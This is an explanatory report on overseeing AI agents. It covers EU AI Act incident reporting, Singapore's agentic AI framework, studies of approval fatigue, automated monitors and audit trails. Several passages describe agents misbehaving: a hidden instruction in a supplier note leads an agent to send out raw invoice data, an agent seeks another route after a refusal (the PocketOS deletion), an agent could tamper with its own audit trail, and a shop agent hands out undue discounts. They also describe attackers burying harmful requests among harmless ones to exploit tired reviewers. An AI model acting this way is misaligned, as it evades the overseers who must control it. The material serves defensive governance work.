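### Reporting a serious incident

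An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, as the law firm Freshfields explains. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an unofficial copy of the law, lists them: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The breach of fundamental rights obligations matters most for a recruitment agent because it can include unlawful discrimination.

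The main reporting duty falls on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, it must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest dates run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident:

- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days after a death
- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

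The provider may submit an incomplete report at first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. A vendor that installed a corrected model without telling them first could break this rule. A deployer that can't reach the provider must do the reporting itself.

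Where sector rules already require equivalent reports, the Act requires reports only of incidents involving fundamental rights. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Commission's draft guidance applies this limit to critical infrastructure under the NIS2 directive. A company may therefore have to report discrimination under the AI Act but an outage under other notification laws.

### A recruitment agent in February 2028

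In this invented case, a Dutch retailer uses a vendor's agent to fill warehouse and office jobs. The agent reads applications, ranks them, books interviews and sends each day's rejections at 17:00. The vendor put the agent on the market in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply.

The retailer appoints a senior recruiter as overseer and trains a deputy. Both can stop the agent without asking the head of human resources, who wants the jobs filled quickly. They can see each applicant's ranking, the system's explanation for it, the queue of unsent messages and a comparison of invitation rates across applicant groups. The retailer tells applicants that it uses AI to assess them, as Article 26 requires. It has also informed its works council, since existing employees may apply.

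The agent starts on a new batch on Monday 31 January. On Wednesday at 11:00 the recruiter opens the comparison. Of 400 applicants, 100 have a career gap of more than a year. The agent has invited 4 of them (4%) and 60 of the other 300 (20%). Many of those with gaps are women returning from parental leave. If the gaps were irrelevant to the jobs, about 20 of the 100 should have received invitations.

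The recruiter doesn't know whether the agent has discriminated unlawfully, because the vacancies may have required recent experience. But the figures give the retailer reason to consider that there is a risk to fundamental rights, so it must suspend the agent. By then, the agent has sent 118 rejections on Monday and 132 on Tuesday, and another 86 are due to go out that afternoon.

She presses the stop button and checks that the 86 messages are no longer in the queue, because the vendor's mail server might still send them after the agent stops. The 64 invited candidates keep their interviews. The retailer informs the vendor and the market surveillance authority that day. Recruiters then reread the 96 rejected applications with career gaps, which takes about ten hours at six minutes each.

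On Friday 4 February, the vendor finds that an update made the agent treat any career gap as a sign of unreliability. The retailer and the vendor now have good reason to treat the case as a serious incident. If the 15-day reporting period starts that Friday, the vendor must report by 19 February. A cautious vendor would count from Wednesday and report by 17 February. The vendor must also tell the authority before making any change to the agent that could hide the cause.

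If the retailer had built the agent itself, it would be both provider and deployer. It would have had to design the stop button and would now have to report the incident. It might also have had nobody outside its own staff to ask why the agent penalized career gaps.

### The overseer and the data protection officer

A recruiter who stops hiring in a busy month may annoy her manager, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act protects her from the consequences. EU law protects data protection officers, who monitor how an organisation handles personal data, much better. Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR govern their role.

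| | Overseer under the AI Act | Data protection officer under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint one | Deployers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, and organisations whose core work involves monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale |
| What the person can do | Override the system and stop it | Advise, monitor compliance and deal with the data protection authority |
| Independence | No specific rule | Takes no instructions on how to do the job and reports to the highest level of management |
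| Dismissal | No specific protection | The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job |
| Conflicts of interest | No specific rule | The officer may have other duties only if they create no conflict |

Unlike the data protection officer, who has no power under the GDPR to halt anything, the overseer can halt the system. But the overseer lacks the officer's strong protection and depends on ordinary employment law. National law may protect overseers further, since the Act lets member states adopt rules that favour workers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

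Full independence would be awkward for most overseers. The recruiter notices odd rankings because she fills vacancies every week, and her manager must be able to direct that work. But the retailer could still protect her decision to stop the agent. It could promise in writing not to penalise anyone for halting an agent in good faith, even if it was a false alarm, and let the recruiter appeal to someone outside human resources if her manager tries to overrule her.

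The AI Act does not forbid one person from serving as both overseer and data protection officer, but the GDPR's rule on conflicts of interest could. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden, that such a conflict can arise if a data protection officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. An overseer who sets the agent's ranking criteria or decides which scores to override comes close to making such decisions. As data protection officer, the same person would then have to judge whether those decisions were lawful.

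A data protection officer who also works in compliance can have a conflict of interest. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. A company should therefore not make its data protection officer the daily overseer of an agent that handles applicants' data. Letting the officer stop the agent in an emergency is easier to defend, as it is for compliance staff, provided that someone else approves the restart.

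### The overseer as a liability sponge

Critics of human oversight call the person in this position a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for failures they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a similar effect as a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

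An accident in 2018 shows how this can happen. An Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a pedestrian. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers, whose job made them likely to lose concentration because the car mostly drove itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

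Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, while creating an illusion of control. The retailer's overseer could easily have been in that position if the vendor's screen had displayed only one applicant at a time. She would have seen 400 plausible rankings and no pattern, and her employer could still have told a court that a trained person had been watching.

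The Act puts the legal duties on the provider and deployer, and a deployer that appoints someone without the necessary competence, authority or support breaches Article 26. But the Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining that person, and vague words such as "necessary support" leave room for argument about cases such as a recruiter who has one hour a day to oversee 2,000 applications, or 1.8 seconds for each.

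Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or halt individual outputs. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns over days or weeks and can change the system. In the third, compliance officers enforce the organisation's legal and contractual obligations. At the retailer, the recruiter would handle single applications, an analyst would check invitation rates and a compliance officer could demand a suspension. This arrangement would probably have caught the fault even if the recruiter had missed it.

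Adding layers of oversight, like giving more people a kill switch, may lead each person to wait for another to act. The EU's voluntary code of practice for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models addresses this by defining four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Article 26 requires much less detail from deployers. A deployer could copy the list of tasks and write beside each overseer's name what that person can see, what they can stop and how much time they have.

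Such a record would make it harder to blame someone unfairly after a failure. If the recruiter could see the invitation rates and ignored them for a month, she should be held responsible. If the retailer never bought the report that showed them, responsibility should fall on the manager who chose the cheaper version. A company could also exploit the record by giving its overseer as little as possible and claiming that nobody was at fault, so a senior manager should have to sign it.

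### When an agent acts too fast to oversee

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems that companies design to work largely without people. Article 14 refers to interpreting, overriding and reversing an "output". That wording fits a score on a screen better than a rejection email that an applicant has already read, which even a well-supported overseer can't take back.

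The harm can also build up slowly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An overseer watching each sale might have stopped the PlayStation giveaway but would probably have let most of the discounts pass.

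Neither problem makes Article 14 unworkable, because it lets the provider build in measures that don't depend on a person reacting fast enough to catch every mistake. These measures must suit the agent's autonomy and risks. The retailer's case offers a way to test three of them.

The first is a delay. If the agent had held each day's rejections for 48 hours, all 336 would still have been waiting when the recruiter opened the comparison on Wednesday morning, and she could have cancelled the 250 that actually went out. Applicants would have heard two days later. But if she had opened it on Friday, Monday's and Tuesday's rejections would already have gone out, so the delay has to be longer than the time between checks.

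The second is a circuit breaker that halts the agent when one group's invitation rate falls below half of another's. By Monday afternoon, the agent had invited one of 35 applicants with career gaps and 21 of the other 105 (20%). If applicants with career gaps had also had a 20% chance of being invited, the probability of one invitation or none among the 35 would have been about 0.4%. The circuit breaker could have stopped the agent before it sent any rejections. With only ten such applicants, though, chance alone would produce no invitations about 11% of the time, so the rule needs a minimum number of cases.

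A circuit breaker also catches only what someone has decided to measure. The retailer compared career gaps, so the breaker would have missed a bias against certain postcodes. The 2026 amendment makes some of these comparisons easier, because a new Article 4a lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

The third is to give the agent less power. Like IMDA, Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing limits outside the language model. They advise providers to list every external action an agent can take, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A provider making such a list would have identified sending rejections as irreversible.

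They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently satisfy the Act. This is persuasive for an agent that keeps changing through its own memory and feedback, because an overseer can't understand the limits of such a system. It applies less to the retailer's agent, because the vendor could trace the fault to one update. A provider can make drift easier to trace by fixing the model version, limiting what the agent remembers and testing it on the same set of past applications after every change.

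If neither a delay nor an automatic limit makes an action safe enough, the agent should not be able to take it alone. The retailer's agent could rank applicants and draft the rejections, and a recruiter could approve each batch before it goes out. This would protect applicants only if the recruiter read the drafts closely, which people who approve a machine's work often fail to do.

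## Human approval in Singapore's framework, and whether it works

A recruiter who has to approve hundreds of rejections a day may soon stop reading them. To prevent this, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is more specific about when an agent should wait for a person's approval and how a company can check that the person is paying attention. Experiments and field data published in 2026 suggest that companies need this check, because reviewers approve many requests they should refuse.

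Josephine Teo, who heads Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), launched the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance for organisations. It is voluntary, though other laws still apply to what a company's agents do. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The new version added ways to guard against automation bias. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, so a company has to choose where to focus its reviewers' attention.

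### Four groups, and PwC's version

IMDA's example divides responsibility for agents among four groups inside a company. Senior decision makers set the goals, choose which uses to permit, limit the data agents can reach and establish how staff escalate problems. Product teams design the agent, test it before launch, monitor it afterwards and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams protect it. Users follow the company's policies, attend training and report faults promptly.

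The division matters when an approval goes wrong. If a clerk approves a payment to a fraudulent account, the clerk may have been careless. But the product team may also have built a screen that hid the change of bank details, or a director may have let the agent handle payments that were too large. If the company looks only at what the clerk did, it will probably leave those other problems in place and make the same mistake again.

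PwC Singapore divides the work differently for its report-drafting agents. Alongside the use case owner, a technology risk team advises on controls and access rights. The AI Factory, PwC's development team, builds and monitors the system and handles changes to the underlying model, so users don't have to. Subject specialists treat the agents' text as a first draft, checking and correcting it before anyone relies on it.

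The specialists know enough to spot a wrong figure, which is a strength of this arrangement, but they also want their reports finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that the person who approves an agent's output should not benefit from the approval. The conflict of interest is minor for a draft report, since a specialist can still rewrite a bad paragraph. It would be more serious if a sales manager approved discounts that counted towards her bonus.

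### Which actions wait for a person

IMDA suggests requiring approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions beyond a limit the user has set, such as purchases above a certain amount

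A company can list most of these in advance, but software has to recognise the unusual ones while the agent is working. IMDA also advises companies to keep each request short and make the risk clear. The reviewer should be able to edit a complicated plan as well as accept or reject it. For a high-risk action, the company can ask for a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects it.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, applies different rules to different actions of its coding agent, CodeBuddy.

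| What the agent wants to do | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for that session |
| Run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) | Approval, which lasts permanently for that project or command |
| Send requests over the network | Approval |
| Use outside tools | Rules that allow the tool, ask first or deny it, plus a check when someone connects a new tool server |

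Users and organisations can relax the defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language.

Approvals for shell commands last longest, although a shell command can do far more damage than an edit to one file. If a developer approves a command without thinking, that approval may remain in force for the rest of the project. Tencent partly compensates for this with a monitor that looks for suspicious commands. In IMDA's example, a developer has already allowed a command that fetches documentation, and CodeBuddy can prompt the developer again if a later version also writes an unexpected file.

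With these defaults, the agent at PocketOS would probably have had to ask before sending its deletion command, unless someone had permanently approved that type of command. The developer would still have needed to know that the volume held live data, and could easily have approved a prompt that showed only the command and the volume's identifier.

### When no approver answers

An approval step needs a rule for nights, holidays and broken software. IMDA advises denying an action by default when no supervisor is reachable, or when the action is of a new kind and the company has no approval policy for it. IMDA offers this default as one of several possible safeguards, so a company that adopts the framework still has to decide where to apply it.

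For payments and deletions, the default makes sense because a delay usually does less harm than a mistake. If the agent asks at 19:00 on Friday to pay a supplier and nobody answers, the supplier waits until Monday. A company that can't accept the delay should appoint a deputy rather than let the payment through.

Denying a request is less clearly safe when the requested action is protective. Suppose a security agent asks at 3 a.m. to block an account that an attacker seems to be using. If the system refuses because no one is awake to approve it, the attacker can keep using the account until morning. The company could let the agent suspend the account without approval and require a person to confirm the suspension later, since restoring an account takes a minute.

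A refusal also has to stop the agent if it looks for another route, as the PocketOS agent did, so the system that would carry out the action should enforce the refusal. If the agent tries again, the agent owner should get an alert.

### Two measures and 400 refunds

IMDA recommends two measures of whether human review is working. The override rate is how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and a low rate may mean that they approve everything automatically. The response time is how long each review takes. A short time may signal automation bias, meaning that reviewers trust the agent because it has usually been right, or fatigue, which can make them inattentive even if they don't trust it.

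In this invented case, a reviewer at an online retailer handles 400 refund requests a day from an agent. He spends four seconds on each and rejects two, so his override rate is 0.5% and he spends less than 27 minutes a day reviewing. Four seconds is enough to read a name and an amount but hardly enough to open the order, so his manager has reason to suspect that he is approving requests without checking them.

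The same figures could come from very different days.

| Possible day | Bad requests | Bad requests he rejected | Bad requests he approved | Good requests he rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is reliable and he is attentive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent is unreliable and he misses most errors | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| He clicks "reject" twice at random | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

He made no mistakes on the first day and caught none of the bad requests on the third, but the manager can't tell those days apart without knowing how many requests were bad. Overall accuracy wouldn't help much either, because if only two of the 400 requests were bad, someone who approved them all unread would be right 99.5% of the time.

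One way to find out is to have someone recheck a sample of the approved requests, as auditors do. Mitchell and colleagues describe another way, which is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. The retailer could insert a refund for an order that never existed and set the payment system to block it if he approves it. A handful of these tests would not be enough, because even if he caught ten out of ten, his true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or they will only measure how well he spots obvious fakes.

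The two measures are more useful when the manager compares them across requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time increases with the complexity of the agent's work. If the reviewer spends four seconds on both a €20 refund and a €5,000 one, he isn't looking more closely when more money is at risk.

They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adapt their behaviour when a measure becomes a target. If the retailer demands an override rate of at least 5%, he can reject 20 requests a day at random. If it demands 15 seconds per request, he can sit idle for 11 of them. The retailer would do better to use the figures to decide when he needs a break or a smaller queue, and to keep them out of his performance review.

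### What happens when people review agents

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the approval screen matters. Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

A bad request can look harmless to the person reviewing it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. A reviewer can recognise the violation only by connecting the file to what happened several steps earlier.

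| What reviewers saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

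With the conventional short prompt, reviewers approved more than half of the bad requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect was 7.9 percentage points fewer bad approvals, with a range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

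These results complicate IMDA's advice to avoid long logs in approval requests. Reviewers who had the log did much better than those who had only a short description, although they took more than twice as long. A company that shortened its requests by leaving out the history would probably make its reviewers perform worse. It should summarise the history and let reviewers open the records behind the summary. Reviewers could still miss faults that depend on a chain of several steps. Of the 30 requests with such faults, the group with the summary and the group with the log each approved 7.

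The volunteers were not trained reviewers, and they had no job or money at stake. Half the requests they saw were bad. Someone who sees one bad request in a thousand may look less carefully, so error rates at work could be higher, though training and experience might lower them.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, using records of 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest reviews than in their earliest.

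Over the same months, approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. The agents' changes stayed about the same size. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern best. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and developers updated the agents during the year. If the agents were making fewer mistakes, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less.

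The study also shows that response time can mislead. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers left fewer comments. Those hours probably measured how long the code waited in a queue, but a manager who followed IMDA's rule of thumb would have taken the increase as a sign of more careful review. A company should measure response time from when the reviewer opens the request.

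### Why reviewers stop looking

The number of requests is part of the explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another sometimes bypassed them. According to a figure cited in the study, Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That is an override rate of about 7%, which, like the refund reviewer's 0.5%, can't show how many approvals were mistakes.

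Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action; some cases involved both. For example, a prompt may ask permission to run a setup script without revealing what the script will do. The reports show that an agent designed to ask for approval may run without it, because users who face hundreds of prompts per session have a strong reason to disable them. They can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, since few people report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

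Mitchell and colleagues see a more basic problem than tiredness, which is that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight needs. Their position paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. People who no longer do the work lose practice and become less aware of what is happening, yet they have to step in for the rare cases the agent can't handle. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. If developers also train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals could train them to produce plans that are easy to approve.

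The argument is plausible, but some of the evidence is indirect. For instance, they cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is a very different task from approving refunds. They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks someone to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. That explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it, and the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed may have been adapting sensibly.

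Their practical advice doesn't depend on the strongest version of the argument. They recommend that reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks, practise regularly without AI and record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. The last measure would take too long for 400 refunds but would suit a lending decision. A bank could ask an underwriter to estimate an applicant's income before showing them the agent's figure.

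### Asking less often

If reviewers' attention is limited, a company may catch more errors by asking them for fewer approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. After 300 harmless requests, the second reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one out of habit, so the second system can be less safe. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones.

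The refund reviewer's 27 minutes a day illustrate the trade-off. Suppose 20 of the 400 requests are bad and he catches two. The retailer then uses a rule to send him only the 40 riskiest, which gives him 40 seconds for each in the same total time. If the rule selects 12 of the 20 bad requests and he catches about two-thirds of those, as the volunteers with the full log did, he stops eight.

The other eight bad requests now go through without review. The new arrangement is still better than the old one, and would be even if the rule selected only four of the bad requests. But if the retailer picked the 40 at random, they would contain two bad requests on average, and the reviewer would usually catch one or two. Reducing the number of approvals therefore helps only if the company can tell which actions are risky.

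IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells business automation, made this choice for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

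Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, but a reset can have consequences that can't be undone. If an impostor requests one, the IT team can change the password again the next day, but the impostor may already have read the user's emails. The agent asks the requester to confirm the solution, but an impostor would confirm it too. A company that copies these tiers should judge reversibility by the possible consequences and require a separate identity check before a reset.

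Restricting the agent can also remove the need for approval. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) lets its developers run coding agents in sandboxes, closed environments where the agents can execute some commands without asking each time. The developer has fewer prompts to read, and if the sandbox has no access to live data, a mistaken deletion inside it does little harm.

### Automated monitoring

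Software can check every action because it doesn't get tired. IMDA suggests using statistical methods to detect unusual sequences of actions, agents to monitor other agents, and alerts to flag events such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool.

Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that records what an agent does and tracks where the contents of each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block one agent's actions, the share of cases in which a harmful action took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. No approval screen in their experiment reduced bad approvals nearly as much, though the two tests used different cases and measures.

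In this design, the reviewer's errors depend on the monitor's, because the reviewer reads a summary that the monitor supplies. When the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer sees a reassuring screen. So if the monitor misses 10.8% of violations and the reviewer approves 24.2%, multiplying those rates does not show that only 2.6% would get past both. A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the payment system's record of a supplier's bank details.

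A monitor also needs a stated limit to enforce. It can detect that a file contains raw invoice data when the user asked only for totals. It would have more trouble judging whether a refund is fair or a supplier's explanation makes sense, so a company should reserve its reviewers' time for those cases.

### Giving a reliable agent more freedom

A company can start with strict approval and relax it as the agent proves reliable. GovTech took a similar approach to who could use two coding assistants and what the assistants could connect to. In October 2025 it released them only to its own employees, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. While access was limited, it prepared central logging and other controls. It has since begun extending access to developers in other agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

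Experienced users seem to make a similar change for themselves. Anthropic has found that they let its agents act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt them more often. Watching and interrupting may be a better use of their attention than approving every step, but it only works if the agent's mistakes develop slowly enough to interrupt, so it would not have saved the PocketOS database.

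The difficulty is deciding how much evidence is enough. If an agent completes 400 actions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, or three a day at the retailer's volume. To be similarly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 actions without a serious error, which would take 75 days. That standard may be reasonable for small refunds, but a company might want to keep the approval step for large payments however good the agent's record is.

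The record is also reliable only if the reviewer checks refunds carefully. If he takes four seconds to approve almost every refund, three months without rejections might mean that the agent is excellent or that he has stopped reading the requests. The retailer should base its decision on refunds that someone has checked properly, including for complaints and losses that emerged later.

Even a well-checked record of thousands of ordinary refunds is weak evidence of how the agent will respond to a hidden instruction in a customer's message, and a new model may behave differently from the one that produced the record. IMDA recommends that a model update or a change in the agent's autonomy trigger a full governance review. The retailer could sensibly restore the earlier approval limits after each model update, until the new version has passed the same tests and built up its own record.

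## Auditing agents and the people who oversee them

A company that relaxes its approval rules because an agent has a good record is trusting whoever checked the record. Internal audit is responsible for this kind of checking. With agents, auditors have to examine both the software and the people who are supposed to stop it when it goes wrong. Under voluntary standards, companies should assign that responsibility and review how well it works. But only a test can show an auditor whether the clerk on duty can cut off an agent on a Friday afternoon.

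### What NIST asks for

The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. One of its intended outcomes, MANAGE 2.4, calls for working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It also calls for the responsibilities for doing this to be "assigned and understood". An auditor can read a document to check that the responsibilities are assigned, but has to question the people named in it to check that they understand them.

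NIST's *Manage*, part of an online playbook for the framework, explains when a company may need to switch a system off, such as when a risk exceeds the company's tolerance or when nobody can reduce a risk in time. The playbook suggests that companies regularly review the thresholds for deactivation, plan for backup systems and preserve evidence for investigators. After a deactivation, they should look for the root cause and set criteria for putting the system back into use.

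MANAGE 2.4 doesn't specify which role should have stop authority, how quickly a stop must work or who approves the restart. NIST, which is revising the framework, also describes the playbook as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full, so an auditor can't fault a company for ignoring a suggestion unless the company has adopted it as policy. Secure Controls Framework's *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* (2026), a catalogue entry based on similar wording, is easier to audit because it requires defined criteria and a responsible party. The auditor can ask to see the criteria and meet the person.

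### What an ISO certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. Outside bodies can certify that a company meets the standard.

The standard requires a programme of internal audits. According to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, the company must define the scope and criteria of each audit, choose objective and impartial auditors, report the results to the relevant managers and keep the evidence. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that managers must also meet periodically to review whether the system is effective.

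In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for AI certifiers meant to ensure that they are competent and rigorous (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI certification as a new market in which staff need specific competence.

A certificate shows that outside auditors found the management system met the standard when they examined it, not that anyone can stop a particular agent. The company defines which parts of its business the system covers, so the certificate may not cover an invoice agent that the finance department bought by itself. IAPP says companies can also decide what to monitor and measure. A company could count how many employees had completed AI training without ever measuring how long it takes to stop an agent.

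Certification is still useful, because a company that has to audit itself and keep the results will find it harder to forget a known fault. But a customer relying on the certificate should ask for its scope and the date and result of the last stop drill.

### Reconstructing one payment

Auditors and incident leads both need an audit trail that lets them reconstruct a single action. The table lists eight things the trail should contain, using one of the false payments from the invented invoice case as an example.

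| Item | Entry for the false payment | What remains unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The invoice agent's ID, and that of any sub-agent involved | Which program to stop |
| Model version | The exact version in use that morning | Whether a recent update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Instruction | "Pay approved invoices due today", and the forged email the agent read | Whether an employee or an attacker prompted the payment |
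| Delegated authority | The accounts manager's permission to pay existing suppliers up to €10,000 | Whether the agent exceeded its limits |
| Tool call | The request sent to the bank at 9:42, with the account and amount | What the agent asked the bank to do |
| Result | The bank's reference number and confirmation of payment | Whether the money left |
| Approval | None required at this amount; otherwise the approver's name, the time and what the screen displayed | Whether a person could have noticed the problem |
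| Stop | The clerk's pause at 10:00, and when the agent lost access | Whether any later action got past the stop |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and recommends authorising and recording an agent's work at the level of individual tool calls. It argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. It concludes that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

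They also separate the chain of authority from the origin of the information an agent acts on. In the false payment, the accounts manager had authorised the agent to pay that supplier, so the chain of authority was in order, but the fault was in the email. If the company had recorded only who authorised what, the payment would have looked proper.

The audit trail should also include refused requests. If an agent has tried eleven times to open the payroll system and failed each time, someone should find out why.

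### Protecting the trail, and deleting parts of it

An agent that can write to its own audit trail can also remove or change entries. A planted instruction or a clumsy attempt to free disk space could cause this even if the agent has no motive to tamper. The consultancy Bain advises companies to keep a tamperproof trail that non-engineers can follow. In the invoice case, the gateway between the agent and the bank could record each request as it passes through and store the entries where neither the agent nor the team that runs it can change them.

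Hash chains help to expose tampering, but someone who controls the whole log can alter an old entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it, which leaves a chain that looks intact. To catch this, the company can copy the latest fingerprint every hour to a system that other people control. The auditor then compares the copies with the log.

Keeping a complete trail can conflict with privacy law. A recruitment agent's trail contains CVs, and even an invoice agent's trail contains names and emails. The GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can often ask them to delete it, with exceptions for legal duties and claims. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but fraud or discrimination may come to light long after that.

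A company can reduce the conflict by storing the content of emails and CVs separately and putting only their fingerprints in the chain. It can then delete the content after, say, a year without breaking the chain, and keep the times, agent IDs and decisions for longer. Anyone could work out something short, such as a phone number, from its fingerprint by trying every possibility. The company can prevent this by adding a random value before calculating the fingerprint and deleting that value along with the content.

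After the deletion, an investigator could still tell that the agent had read a certain file, but not what was in it. Compliance staff should therefore agree on retention periods with the data protection officer and be able to suspend deletion when an incident begins.

### An audit of the invoice agent

Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that executives ask whether their company can list every agent, trace what each one did in the last 24 hours and revoke any agent's access within minutes. An auditor has to test their answers. The invented case continues six months after the forged email, when the manufacturer's internal auditors examine the invoice agent.

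The auditor begins with the inventory of agents. Bain recommends that it record each agent's owner, permissions, degree of autonomy, stage of development and permitted models. The manufacturer's inventory lists 14 agents. The auditor makes her own list from login records, the bank's list of authorised connections and the model provider's bills, and finds 17. Two of the three missing agents are pilots that nobody switched off. The third is a sub-agent that reads suppliers' emails for the invoice agent and has its own credentials, so staff who relied on the inventory during an incident would have left it running.

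She then looks for the agent owner. The person named in the inventory moved to sales two months ago. His successor knows what the agent does but thinks only IT may stop it. In NIST's terms, the company has assigned the responsibility, but the person who now has it does not understand it.

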